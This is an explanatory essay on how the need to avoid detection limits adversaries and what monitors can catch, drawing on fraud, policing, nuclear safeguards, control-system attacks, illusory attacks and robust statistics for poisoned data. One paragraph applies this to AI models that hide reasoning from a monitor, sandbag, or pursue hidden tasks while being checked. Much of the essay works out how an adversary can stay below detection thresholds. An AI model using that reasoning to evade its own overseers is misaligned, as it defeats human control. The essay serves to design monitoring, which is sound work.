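# How the need to avoid detection limits an adversary, and what monitoring can then catch

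## What it means for an adversary to be watched

Monitoring means observing behaviour and raising an alarm when something looks abnormal. Banks monitor payments, power plants monitor sensor readings, and AI companies monitor the work of their own AI models. Besides catching wrongdoing, monitoring limits the wrongdoing it fails to catch. Anyone who wants to do harm without setting off the alarm has to stay close to normal behaviour, which usually restricts how much harm they can do. Statisticians, security researchers, control engineers and AI safety researchers have all studied this limit in their own fields.

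A clerk who pads expense claims might claim $55 for a $40 taxi ride, and nobody would question it. A $900 claim would bring in far more money, but only once, because the accounts department would then ask for the receipt. So the clerk keeps each claim plausible and steals slowly.

In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 investigated cases, expense schemes typically ran for 18 months before detection and cost the employer about $1,900 a month, compared with 12 months and $9,400 a month for fraud overall. These figures fit the idea that having to stay plausible makes a thief steal slowly, but they don't prove it. Expense claims are small to begin with, and the survey covers only frauds that somebody found, so the best-hidden frauds are missing. The constraint is also uneven. Owners and executives took $20,700 a month and lasted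 23 months, compared with $6,300 a month and 8 months for ordinary employees. An executive has access to more money and probably has more say over what counts as normal.

### The parts

The clerk is the *adversary*, which here means any person, program or AI model that pursues a harmful aim while being watched. The *monitor* is any person, test or model that watches the adversary and raises the alarm. Employees can be monitors too. According to ACFE, 43% of frauds came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

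A monitor needs a picture of normal behaviour, in this case the claims that honest staff hand in for similar trips. Accounting software might compare each new claim with that picture, give it a suspicion score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The employer then responds, perhaps with a polite question, an audit or dismissal. The response matters as much as the alarm, because a clerk who knows that nobody reads the alerts can ignore them.

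The *stealth constraint* requires an adversary's behaviour to look normal enough not to raise an alarm. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026), a paper on attacks against automatic control systems, starts from this constraint. A large enough disturbance can degrade such a system as much as the attacker likes, but monitors detect large anomalies, so an effective attack has to stay hard to detect.

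The *cost of stealth* is how much less an adversary achieves when it has to stay hidden than when nobody is watching. If the clerk would pad each claim by $100 unwatched, but pads by only $35 because the software flags anything more than $40 above the usual amount, the cost of stealth is $65 a claim.

### Two kinds of error

Monitors make mistakes in both directions. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. The *catch rate* is the share of attacks that it flags. Suppose staff hand in 1,000 honest claims and 20 padded ones in a month, and the software flags every claim that exceeds the usual amount by more than some threshold. With invented numbers, three settings of the threshold might give:

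| Threshold | Honest claims flagged | False-positive rate | Padded claims flagged | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| $40 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| $20 | 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 17 of 20 | 85% |

Lowering the threshold catches more padded claims but also flags more honest ones. Improving both rates at once requires a score that separates the two groups better. At the middle setting, the software raises 62 alarms, and 50 of them concern honest claims even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, because honest claims far outnumber padded ones. Someone has to review all those alarms, which is a good reason to insist on a very low false-positive rate and accept the lower catch rate that comes with it.

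Another measure, the *AUC* (short for "area under the curve"), rates the score itself without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random innocent case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say three padded claims score 9, 6 and 4, and four honest claims score 7, 3, 2 and 1. The padded claim has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one padded and one honest claim, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. But an employer who must not flag any honest claim can flag only scores above 7, so the software catches just one of the three padded claims.

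### Catching attacks and weakening them

The table wrongly treats the padded claims as fixed. Once real clerks learn that the software flags anything more than $40 over, they pad by $35, and the catch rate drops to zero. The software has still cut padding from $100 a claim to $35, and without it padding would presumably go back up. An auditor who looked only at the catch rate would miss this and scrap the software.

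A monitor catches some attacks, and it pushes the adversary towards weaker attacks that it will not catch, or towards not attacking at all. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) came close to measuring the weakening effect on its own in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They studied poisoning, in which an attacker slips false examples into the data from which a program learns. On a small artificial dataset of 50 honest points, a single poisoned point cut the program's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. They then added a check that discards any new point too far from its nearest neighbour, and assumed the attacker knew about it. An attacker who exceeded the limit lost the point and did no damage. One who stayed just inside it got the point through every time, but accuracy fell only to about 94%. The check removed about three quarters of the damage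 without ever catching this careful attacker. However, Frederickson and colleagues point out that a strict limit also discards honest data that has drifted over time.

Criminologists distinguish the same two effects in policing. Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, call police "apprehension agents" when they arrest someone after a crime and "sentinels" when their presence prevents it. Their model gives each criminal opportunity its own probability of arrest, *p*. An offender weighs the gain against the expected punishment and other drawbacks, which determines the highest risk they will accept, *p*\*. Offenders take every opportunity at or below *p*\* and leave the rest.

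In the worked example, offenders take every opportunity with a risk below *p*\*, which is set at 0.4. Safe opportunities are scarcer than risky ones, and the share with a risk below any given *p* is *p*³. Offenders therefore take 0.4³, or 6.4%, of all opportunities, and the police solve 30% of the resulting crimes. If the police raise the risk on every opportunity between 0.3 and 0.4 to above 0.4, offenders stop taking those opportunities. Crime falls by more than half, to 0.3³, or 2.7% of opportunities. The catch rate also falls, from 30% to 22.5%, because the remaining crimes are the hardest to solve.

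Conversely, extra patrols that raise the risk at some corner from 0.2 to 0.3, still under *p*\*, prevent no crime there but raise the catch rate. A catch rate averages only over the attacks that adversaries chose to make, and they choose attacks partly because those attacks are hard to catch. Nagin and colleagues credit this point to a 1979 article by Cook. Pogarsky and Loughran (2016), in *The Policy‐to‐Perceptions Link in Deterrence*, consider the catch rate uninformative for research on deterrence.

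The same reasoning shows when deterrence fails. If we ignore other considerations, a clerk who stands to gain $90 from a claim and lose $900 if detected will accept a detection risk of up to 10%. If the gain rises to $900, the acceptable risk reaches 100%. A monitor that only leads to punishment afterwards then deters nobody, so it would have to stop the payment instead.

This assumes that the adversary has at least a rough idea of how closely someone is watching. Raphael (2016), in *Optimal Policing, Crime, and Clearance Rates*, reports an objection by Pickett and Roche, who see no evidence that potential offenders respond to the actual risk of arrest. Their objection is a serious worry for the model, because a clerk who has never heard of the software will pad by $100 and be caught. Monitoring then catches people but doesn't deter them, at least until others hear about the software.

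Restaurant staff do seem to respond to monitoring. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, followed 392 American restaurants as they adopted software that sent managers a weekly report of apparent theft by individual waiters. The installation dates depended on the vendor's schedule, not on how much theft a restaurant had, which makes the estimated effects fairly trustworthy. The software flagged only the most blatant cases, on average $108 a week per restaurant. After adoption, flagged theft fell by $24 a week, or 22%, and revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%.

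Pierce and colleagues offer two explanations for that enormous gap. Waiters who could no longer steal may have worked harder for sales and tips, or the software may have stopped a great deal of theft that it never flagged. The revenue figures alone can't distinguish between the two. The published version of *Cleaning House* attributes the changes mainly to workers behaving differently and much less to staff turnover. On either explanation, a manager who judged the software by its alerts would have missed most of its effect.

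Outside such natural experiments, the weakening effect is hard to measure because it consists of things that didn't happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons, lists deterrence among its objectives. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) nevertheless describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable". Laboratory researchers can measure the effect more easily, because they can run the same attack with and without the monitor and compare the damage.

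### Three meanings of stealth

Writers use "stealthy" for at least three different demands, and an attack can meet one of them and fail another.

An adversary can try to avoid detection by staying close to one original input. Suppose a clerk changes a real taxi receipt from $40 to $48. Only a monitor with access to the original, say through a call to the taxi firm, can measure the change. Research on adversarial examples (inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker alters slightly so that a program misreads them) often uses "stealth" in this sense.

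Behaviour can look typical without being close to a real original. A claim for a dinner that never took place has no original, yet it can look exactly like honest claims. Even a small change to a genuine receipt can make a claim look unusual. A clerk who moves the date by one day may end up claiming for a client lunch on a public holiday.

**An adversary must keep the total over time from looking unusual.** Each of the clerk's claims may look ordinary while the sum for the year does not. The IAEA plans its inspections around this difference. In an abrupt diversion, a state removes a "significant quantity" of nuclear material at once; for plutonium that is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. In a protracted diversion, the state removes the same quantity in small amounts over an accounting period. An interim inventory check can reveal an abrupt diversion. For a protracted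 one, inspectors evaluate the balance of material over the whole period.

Whether an attack stays hidden depends on what the detector looks at and on how the system behaves from one step to the next, so keeping each change small is not enough. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) tested this on a simulated stock-control problem, in which an attacker secretly alters the actions of the program managing the inventory. In one version of the attack, every altered action had to stay within a fixed distance of the original. In another, the attacker had to limit the average statistical evidence that each step gave a detector. This evidence was measured by *KL divergence*, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another and adds up over independent observations. The two attacks did similar damage, but a detector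 that accumulated evidence over time took about three times as long to notice the attack that limited the evidence.

### Where the same problem turns up

Statistics limits what any test can detect, and those limits restrain a long campaign more than a single severe act. People who poison training data or falsify sensor readings have to get their numbers past automatic checks. Someone who hides a message in an ordinary picture can fit in only a limited amount before the picture looks odd. A language model whose written reasoning is monitored might hide part of that reasoning in the text. The maker of an adversarial example may have to fool a detector as well as the program under attack. An AI model that *sandbags*, or deliberately scores below its real ability, has to fail believably. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks such as writing software, could pursue a hidden task while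 another model checks its work.

The need to stay hidden limits adversaries much more in some of these settings than in others. It limits the clerk a lot, but may barely limit an adversary who knows exactly what passes for normal, or who needs only one act that looks unremarkable. Monitoring takes money for salaries and computing, and time to deal with false alarms. The question in each setting is when the need to stay hidden limits the adversary enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

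## How detectability limits total damage but not single severe acts

If an adversary and an honest person would produce nearly the same observations, no monitor can reliably tell them apart. For an adversary who stays within a given statistical distance of honest behaviour, we can calculate the highest catch rate any monitor could achieve, and therefore how much the adversary can do without being caught.

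### The ceiling on any catch rate

Suppose 70% of honest expense claims are small, 25% are medium and 5% are large, while a thieving clerk's claims are 60% small, 25% medium and 15% large. If a monitor that sees only the size of one claim flags the large ones, it will flag 5% of honest claims and 15% of the thief's. If it also flags medium claims, the rates rise to 30% and 40%. The gap is ten percentage points in both cases, and no other rule based on the size of a single claim gives a larger one.

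Statisticians call this largest gap the *total variation distance*. It is the most by which two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any one event, and here it is 0.1. The general limit follows almost directly. Any monitor amounts to a list of observations that trigger an alarm. The false-positive rate and the catch rate are the probabilities that honest behaviour and the adversary's behaviour land on this list. Since both are probabilities of the same event, they can't differ by more than the distance. The miss rate is 1 minus the catch rate, which gives

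false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, no monitor catches more than 15% of attacks. If the reviewers can only handle a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the maximum drops to 10.1%. These limits apply however the monitor reaches its decision, whether it is a human auditor, an AI model or a simple rule. They are guaranteed only if the monitor sees nothing beyond the observations in question.

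The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* (Mao, 2022) prove the bound and identify the best monitor. That monitor computes how many times more likely the adversary would be to produce an observation than an honest person would, and raises the alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other monitor with the same false-positive rate has a higher catch rate. With a threshold of 1, the false-positive and miss rates add up to exactly 1 minus the distance, so nobody can improve the bound in general.

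The bound treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which makes sense if attacks are as common as honest behaviour. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, call that assumption unrealistic. The bound still holds, but rare attacks require a very low false-positive rate, and at such rates the catch rate will usually be low too.

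### How evidence adds up

A monitor normally sees more than one claim. Total variation distance is awkward here because the distance for a hundred claims is not a simple multiple of the distance for one. KL divergence is easier to use because it adds up over independent observations. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to an observation, averaged over honest observations. For the two clerks, it is about 0.053 per claim, so 0.53 for 10 claims and 5.3 for 100.

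*Pinsker's inequality* turns this back into a limit on monitors, because it says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. KL divergence adds up over independent observations, so the distance for *n* of them is at most √(*n* × KL / 2), where KL is the divergence for one observation (*Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution*, 2018). The distance between ten of the thief's claims and ten honest ones is therefore at most 0.51.

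Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2, because it then allows a distance of 1, the largest possible. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for divergences this large. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) uses it in a form where the false-positive and miss rates add up to at least half of e<sup>−KL</sup>. After 50 of the thief's claims, this lower bound is only 3.5%, so a good monitor might be close to certain by then.

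Mao's notes also show that if the false-positive rate stays fixed, the best monitor's miss rate shrinks with the number of observations, *n*, roughly as e<sup>−*n* × KL</sup>. An employer who wants to miss the thief only 1% of the time needs about a hundred claims.

A clerk who wants to stay hidden all year must therefore keep the total KL divergence below a fixed limit. With *n* claims, that leaves 1/*n* of the limit for each.

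### Many small shifts

In the simplest case, sensor readings follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary raises every reading by the same small amount δ. The KL divergence is δ²/2 per reading, or *n*δ²/2 for *n* readings, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most δ√*n*/2.

To keep this at 0.1, the adversary has to choose δ = 0.2/√*n*, so the shifts add up to *n* × δ = 0.2√*n*. For 10,000 readings, that is 0.002 per reading and 20 in total. For a million readings, it is 0.0002 per reading and 200 in total. The total damage therefore grows only tenfold when the number of readings grows a hundredfold. If the same adversary would shift each reading by 1 without monitoring, avoiding detection reduces the total shift by 9,980 out of 10,000 in the shorter series and by 999,800 out of a million in the longer one.

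The square root arises because random ups and downs partly cancel, while a steady push in one direction adds up. The sum of 10,000 honest readings typically strays from zero by only about 100, the square root of 10,000, so the adversary's total of 20 is a fifth of the honest variation. With a million readings, the sum typically strays by 1,000, so a total of 200 is also a fifth.

Pinsker's inequality slightly underestimates the total shift the adversary can achieve here. *Lecture 24*, from the Indian Institute of Science, derives the exact distance, which for a total shift of 20 is 0.08 instead of 0.1. An adversary who used the exact formula could reach a total shift of 25. The upper bound on the catch rate is also higher than necessary. Against a total shift of 20, the best possible monitor with a 5% false-positive rate catches only about 7% of attacks, compared with the 15% that the bound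 allows.

These results don't depend much on the bell curve. Mao proves a general version for an adversary whose Hellinger distance (a related measure) from honest behaviour shrinks as the number of observations, *n*, grows. If the distance shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, some monitor eventually makes almost no errors, but if it shrinks faster, the accuracy of every monitor falls towards chance. The same square-root limit applies to hidden messages, except where the sender can imitate innocent output exactly.

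Many real monitors don't wait for *n* readings. They watch continuously and raise the alarm whenever the accumulated evidence gets high enough. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary who faces the best monitor of this kind, knows its average time between false alarms, γ, and chooses how hard to push. They count damage as the size of the push times the average time until the alarm. For γ = 10,000, their formulas give:

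| Push per unit of time | Average time until the alarm | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

An adversary does the most damage by being moderately careful, because a greedy one is stopped quickly and an extremely careful one never achieves much. This maximum damage grows as √γ, so an operator who retunes the monitor to raise a hundred times fewer false alarms lets a well-informed adversary do about ten times more damage. At the quiet end of the table, an alarm is also weak evidence of an attack, since false alarms arrive almost as often as true ones.

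Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extended the result to separate readings and to other kinds of damage. They found that when the damage per reading grows as the KL divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, the greatest total damage grows as γ<sup>1−ρ</sup>. Shifting an average corresponds to ρ = ½, which gives the square root again. When ρ is close to 0, serious damage requires hardly any change in observed behaviour, and the total grows almost in proportion to time. The square-root limit therefore applies to harm that shows in the readings, and an adversary whose harm leaves little trace there gives up much less damage by hiding.

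### Hiding among honest mistakes

Some harm comes as separate events rather than as a small shift in a measured quantity. Suppose a company's programmers make 10,000 changes to its software each year and accidentally introduce an average of 10 serious bugs. If the bugs occur independently and at random, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 3.2. A year with 7 or 13 bugs would therefore not be unusual.

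An adversary on the team adds bugs that look exactly like honest ones, also at random. The monitor sees only the total count. The same calculation as before gives a distance of at most half the average number of added bugs, divided by the standard deviation. To stay within 0.1, the adversary can add a fifth of a standard deviation:

| Changes | Honest bugs | Standard deviation | Bugs the adversary can add | Share of honest bugs |
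|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 63 | 0.06% |

In the smallest company, the adversary can hide less than one bug a year. As the volume grows, it can hide more bugs, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

Suppose the company investigates whenever it finds 16 or more serious bugs in a year. With honest programmers alone, this happens in 4.9% of years. That rises to 8.3% if an adversary adds one bug, 21% with three, and 93% with ten. Counting bugs would therefore expose an adversary who tried to ruin the software, but would rarely expose one who needed only a single serious bug.

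These figures overstate how well the monitor works, because they assume the company knows its honest rate is exactly 10 bugs a year. A new product or a few inexperienced recruits could easily change the true rate by two or three.

Jiang, Nain and Towsley (2020) studied a similar problem in *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server*. An owner sends jobs to a server, and an intruder slips in other jobs when the server falls idle. The owner sees only when their own jobs arrive and finish, and tries to tell from the delays whether an intruder is using the server. They proved that over *n* busy periods, the intruder can hide a number of jobs proportional to √*n*, as long as the intruder's jobs are on average less than twice as long as the owner's.

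An adversary can hide fewer jobs when the jobs are longer. If they are three times as long as the owner's, the number that can stay hidden grows only as the cube root of *n*, the number of busy periods. Ignoring constants, the adversary could then hide 100 jobs instead of 1,000 over a million busy periods. This is because long jobs occasionally cause delays that the owner's own work would almost never produce, and one such delay is strong evidence of an added job. An adversary can also hide fewer acts if they don't quite resemble honest ones.

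How many jobs an intruder can hide also depends on what the owner records. Jiang and colleagues describe a related paper in which the intruder's jobs arrive continuously. If the owner knows how many of their own jobs the server handled in each busy period, the intruder can again hide about √*n* jobs. If the owner instead knows how long each busy period lasted, the intruder can hide only a fixed number, however long the owner watches.

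### One severe act

All these limits concern how much behaviour *differs*. They limit harm only as far as greater harm requires a greater difference.

If the harm always lies between 0 and some maximum *H*, and depends only on things the monitor can see, then the adversary's expected harm exceeds that of honest behaviour by at most *H* times the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.1, the worst case is that a tenth of the probability has moved from outcomes with no harm to outcomes with harm *H*. Expected harm can then rise by at most $100 when *H* is $1,000, but by as much as $1 billion when *H* is $10 billion, so the bound gives little reassurance when a single act could do severe harm.

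An adversary can easily reach the worst case by behaving honestly with probability 90% and otherwise doing the most harmful thing available. The distance from honest behaviour is then at most 0.1, however blatant the harmful act is. The same bound holds if the adversary makes 10,000 software changes and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking at each one. Until the adversary strikes, the record is exactly that of an honest programmer, so it contains no evidence for a statistical test to accumulate.

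However, a small distance doesn't mean that the act would go unnoticed. A monitor that caught every blatant act the moment it happened would still flag only about one in ten of these adversaries, because the other nine never acted. The ceiling on the catch rate applies to adversaries, including those who have done nothing so far, but a company mostly cares about acts. To prevent the harm from a single act, the monitor has to recognise it as abnormal and someone has to respond in time.

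If an employee wires $50 million to an unknown account, a check on individual payments can hold the transfer because it looks nothing like the company's usual ones. The check doesn't need a record of earlier incidents. But if a programmer adds one bug that looks like an ordinary mistake and exposes every customer's records, the company won't notice one more bug in its yearly count. Only a reviewer who understood that particular change could stop it.

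Among 10,000 honest sensor readings, about 13 exceed the average by three standard deviations or more, so one extra reading of that size would not attract attention. A reading six standard deviations above average would stand out immediately, because honest readings almost never go that far. If harm is proportional to the size of the shift, an adversary gains little from a single reading of three standard deviations, compared with the total shift of 20 available from moving all 10,000 readings slightly. But if one such reading trips a safety valve, it may be all the adversary needs.

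Repeated acts make an adversary more likely to be caught. Suppose a check has an independent 15% chance of catching each harmful act that looks ordinary. An adversary who needs one such act succeeds unnoticed 85% of the time, but one who needs ten has only a 20% chance of getting through all of them. Even a weak monitor can therefore protect quite well against plans with many steps, though it protects poorly against a single act. This is a reason to design systems so that severe harm takes several steps, for example by requiring two approvals for a large payment.

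### Attacks on systems that decide step by step

The examples so far treat observations as independent, but they rarely are when a robot or a control program acts in the world. Each action changes the situation, and the next action depends on the new situation. Researchers usually model this as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state, the decision-maker picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Detectability then depends on whole histories of states and actions.

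*Deception in Supervisory Control* (2019) models a supervisor who gives an agent a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and sees how the state changes but not which actions the agent takes. The agent tries to reach its own goal while keeping its histories close, in KL divergence, to those of an obedient agent. Its best strategy is to imitate the rare cases where an obedient agent would have reached that goal by chance.

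This works better the rarer those occasions are. If obedient agents end up there 1% of the time, a supervisor who suspects the goal can flag every such history and wrongly accuse only 1% of obedient agents, but if they end up there half the time, the same rule wrongly accuses half of them and is useless. *Deception in Supervisory Control* also looks for a policy the supervisor can assign that does the task with a required probability and makes the best deception as conspicuous as possible. An employer does something similar by assigning a fixed delivery route instead of only a destination.

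*Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) extends the idea to systems with continuous states, such as a vehicle's position. It justifies the approach with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which sets a lower bound on the sum of the false-positive and miss rates for any test the supervisor uses. This bound rises as the KL divergence falls.

Russo and Proutiere study how long a monitor takes to detect an attack. They call the evidence per step, which they limited in their stock-control experiment, the *information rate*. It is the average KL divergence between the next states that the attacked and unattacked systems would produce. The best monitor's delay in detecting the attack is roughly the logarithm of the time it allows between false alarms, divided by this rate, so halving the rate doubles the delay.

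Russo and Proutiere also show that the decision-maker's loss is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions that two different actions could produce. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the decision-maker discounts the future by 1% a step, the constant is 19,800. The decision-maker can never lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005. They admit that the bound may be loose, but take it as a hint that in some systems no policy can withstand altered actions, so the victim would do better to detect the attack.

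### Attacks that nobody can detect

The distance can be exactly zero even when the harm is large. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who falsifies what a decision-maker observes. An *ε-illusory attack* does as much damage as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the histories the victim normally sees and those it sees under attack at or below ε. In a *perfect illusory attack* the divergence is zero. The victim's observations then have exactly their usual probabilities, so no test on them can do better than guessing, no matter how long it runs.

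The paper's smallest example has a single step. The world is in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the victim then sees the first state two thirds of the time. Over 30 rounds, it would see that state about 20 times instead of the expected 10, which is far outside normal variation.

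The perfect illusory attack lies every time the world is in the first state, and half the time when it is in the second. The reports then have the usual proportions, 1/3 and 2/3. The victim still chooses correctly in a third of the rounds and earns 1/6 on average. So in this example, becoming completely undetectable reduces the attacker's damage by one sixth.

This doesn't contradict the bound of *H* times the distance, which holds only when the harm depends on what the monitor sees. Here the harm depends on the true state, which the attacker has hidden.

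Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested attacks on four standard simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The victim's anomaly detector, which had a false-positive rate of 3%, almost always caught earlier kinds of attack but very rarely caught ε-illusory attacks. The earlier attacks did more damage when alarms had no consequences. When the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure, the ε-illusory attacks did the most damage on average. However, the researchers had adjusted ε to this detector's sensitivity, so a different detector might have caught more of the ε-illusory attacks.

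Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks and said whether anything looked suspicious. They readily spotted the earlier attacks, but their answers for ε-illusory attacks didn't differ significantly from their answers for untouched videos. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

A perfect illusory attack can't be detected through the channel that the attacker controls, but it may be detectable through others. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can't see its reward during the attack, and Russo and Proutiere set up their problem so that the reward reveals nothing about the attack. If the victim in the one-step example could see its reward, earning 1/6 instead of 1 would reveal the attack within a few dozen rounds. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore suggest that software alone may not be enough, and recommend protecting the sensors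 and the wider system as well.

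## Poisoned data and falsified sensor readings

An adversary who can't change a system directly may be able to change the data it learns from or the signals it acts on. For both kinds of tampering, researchers have proved how much the adversary gives up by staying hidden. The adversary gives up a lot when the target is an average computed from partly false data. When the target is a machine under automatic control, the adversary may give up anything from almost nothing to everything, depending on which signals the adversary controls and whether the machine is stable on its own.

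### Moving an average

Suppose a company wants to estimate the average of some quantity, and an adversary supplies a fraction ε of the data points. The honest values have a standard deviation of 1. If the adversary places all its points at a distance *D* from the honest average, the overall average moves by

shift = ε × *D*.

With ε = 0.01, moving the average by one standard deviation requires false points 100 standard deviations away. The variance reacts much more strongly, because it depends on squared distances:

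variance = (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)*D*².

The first term comes from the spread of the honest points and the second from the gap between honest and false points. Doubling the shift quadruples the second term. For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Distance of the false points | Shift of the average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 3.33 | 0.033 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,901 |

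If the company raises an alarm when the variance exceeds 1.1, the adversary can move the average by only 0.033 standard deviations without triggering it. Without the check, the adversary could move the average by any amount. The check needs enough data to keep false alarms rare. Among 1,000 honest points from a bell curve, the variance exceeds 1.1 by chance about 1.5% of the time, but among 10,000 it practically never does.

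Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, consider a stronger adversary, who sees all the data and may replace any fraction ε of it. Deleting honest points from one side also moves the average, and it lowers the variance, so the false points can lie further out before they set off the alarm. On a bell curve with ε = 0.01, an adversary who swaps the lowest values for a cluster of high ones can move the average by about 0.07 without being detected, which is twice as far as the weaker adversary can move it but still very little.

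Collecting more data doesn't reduce this damage. In the earlier example of 10,000 shifted sensor readings, the monitor knew the honest average, so even a tiny shift became visible as readings accumulated. Here the company is trying to estimate the honest average, so it can't test for a change in it. Diakonikolas and Kane show that every method can be wrong by an amount proportional to ε, however many points it uses. The adversary can choose false points that make the data look exactly like a mixture of other false points and honest data with a slightly different average. On a bell curve with ε = 0.01, two honest averages 0.025 apart can produce identical data, so any estimate must be off by about 0.013 in one of the two cases, and the data give no evidence of the error.

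For a single quantity, the median already reaches this limit. If 1% of the points are false, they move the median by at most 0.013 standard deviations, even if they are a million standard deviations away. Checking the variance becomes important when each point consists of many measurements.

### Why checks on single points fail

Suppose each point has 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Squared deviations add up, so an honest point typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the average, and almost all honest points lie between 97 and 103. A check on individual points can therefore discard only those beyond about 103.

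An adversary with 1% of the points can place them all at distance 100 in the same direction. They all pass the check, and the average moves by 1, thirty times the shift possible under the variance check for a single quantity. The shift is ε√*d* for *d* measurements per point, so it grows with the number of measurements. Taking the median of each measurement separately doesn't solve the problem, because 10,000 errors of 0.013 combine into a total error of about 1.3.

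A false point can't be identified on its own, because every honest point is equally extreme in some direction. But the honest points all lie in different directions while the false ones share a single direction, so the variance of the whole dataset along that direction is about 100 instead of 1.

If the adversary scattered the false points in random directions, nobody could tell them from genuine ones, but their effects would mostly cancel. In a dataset of 10 million points, 100,000 of them false, the scattered points would move the average by only about 0.003. A monitor can ignore them, since it only has to find what Diakonikolas and Kane call the "consequential outliers".

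If the company checks the variance in every direction, the adversary is again limited to a shift of about 0.033, no matter how many measurements each point has. This check requires much more data, because honest points also vary more in some directions than in others by chance. With 10,000 measurements per point, the largest variance in any direction among a million honest points would be about 1.2, which would set off the alarm. With 10 million points, it would be about 1.06.

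### The filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, a paper first presented in 2016, turned this reasoning into a method for removing the harmful points. Earlier methods that ran in reasonable time could tolerate only a fraction of false points that shrank as the number of measurements grew. The *filter* works as follows:

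1. Discard points that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Compute the average of the remaining points, and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
3. If that variance is close to the honest value of 1, stop and report the average.
4. Otherwise, reduce each point to a single number, its position along that direction.
5. Find a distance from the average beyond which there are far more points than a bell curve would allow. Discard those points and return to step 2.

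Stopping at step 3 is safe because false points can't move the average far without increasing the variance in some direction. Step 5 may also discard genuine points, but Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, given enough bell-curve data and a small ε, fewer than a third of the discarded points are genuine, so every round leaves the data cleaner.

Suppose 1% of the points lie five standard deviations out along one direction. The variance there is 1.24, so the filter goes on to step 4. A bell curve would put fewer than one point in a million that far out, so step 5 discards the cluster. If the adversary moves the cluster in to three standard deviations, the variance is only 1.08, and the filter stops and keeps every false point. The average is then off by only 0.03 standard deviations, so the filter has limited the damage without catching anything, as with the clerk who pads claims by $35.

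The filter relies on knowing how rare extreme honest points are. If the company knows only that the honest variance is limited, a cluster far from the average might be genuine. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version for such data that discards points at random, with more distant points more likely to go. Its error grows with √ε, whereas the error for bell-curve data is nearly proportional to ε. If the adversary's share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the guaranteed error falls about 70-fold for bell-curve data, but only tenfold for the less predictable data. Apart from constant factors, no method can do better on the less predictable data, so the adversary can hide some false points among honest extremes whichever method the company uses.

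Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 measurements per point and 10% false points. Its error was almost the same as that of averaging only the genuine points. When they instead discarded individual points that lay too far out, the error grew steadily with the number of measurements per point.

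They also tried the filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. Plotting these data along their two main directions of variation produces something close to a map of Europe. Adding false points made the map unrecognisable, and discarding distant points one by one didn't restore it. The filter mostly did, but it also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, so they looked much like a small group of false points. A monitor can easily flag an honest minority for the same reason.

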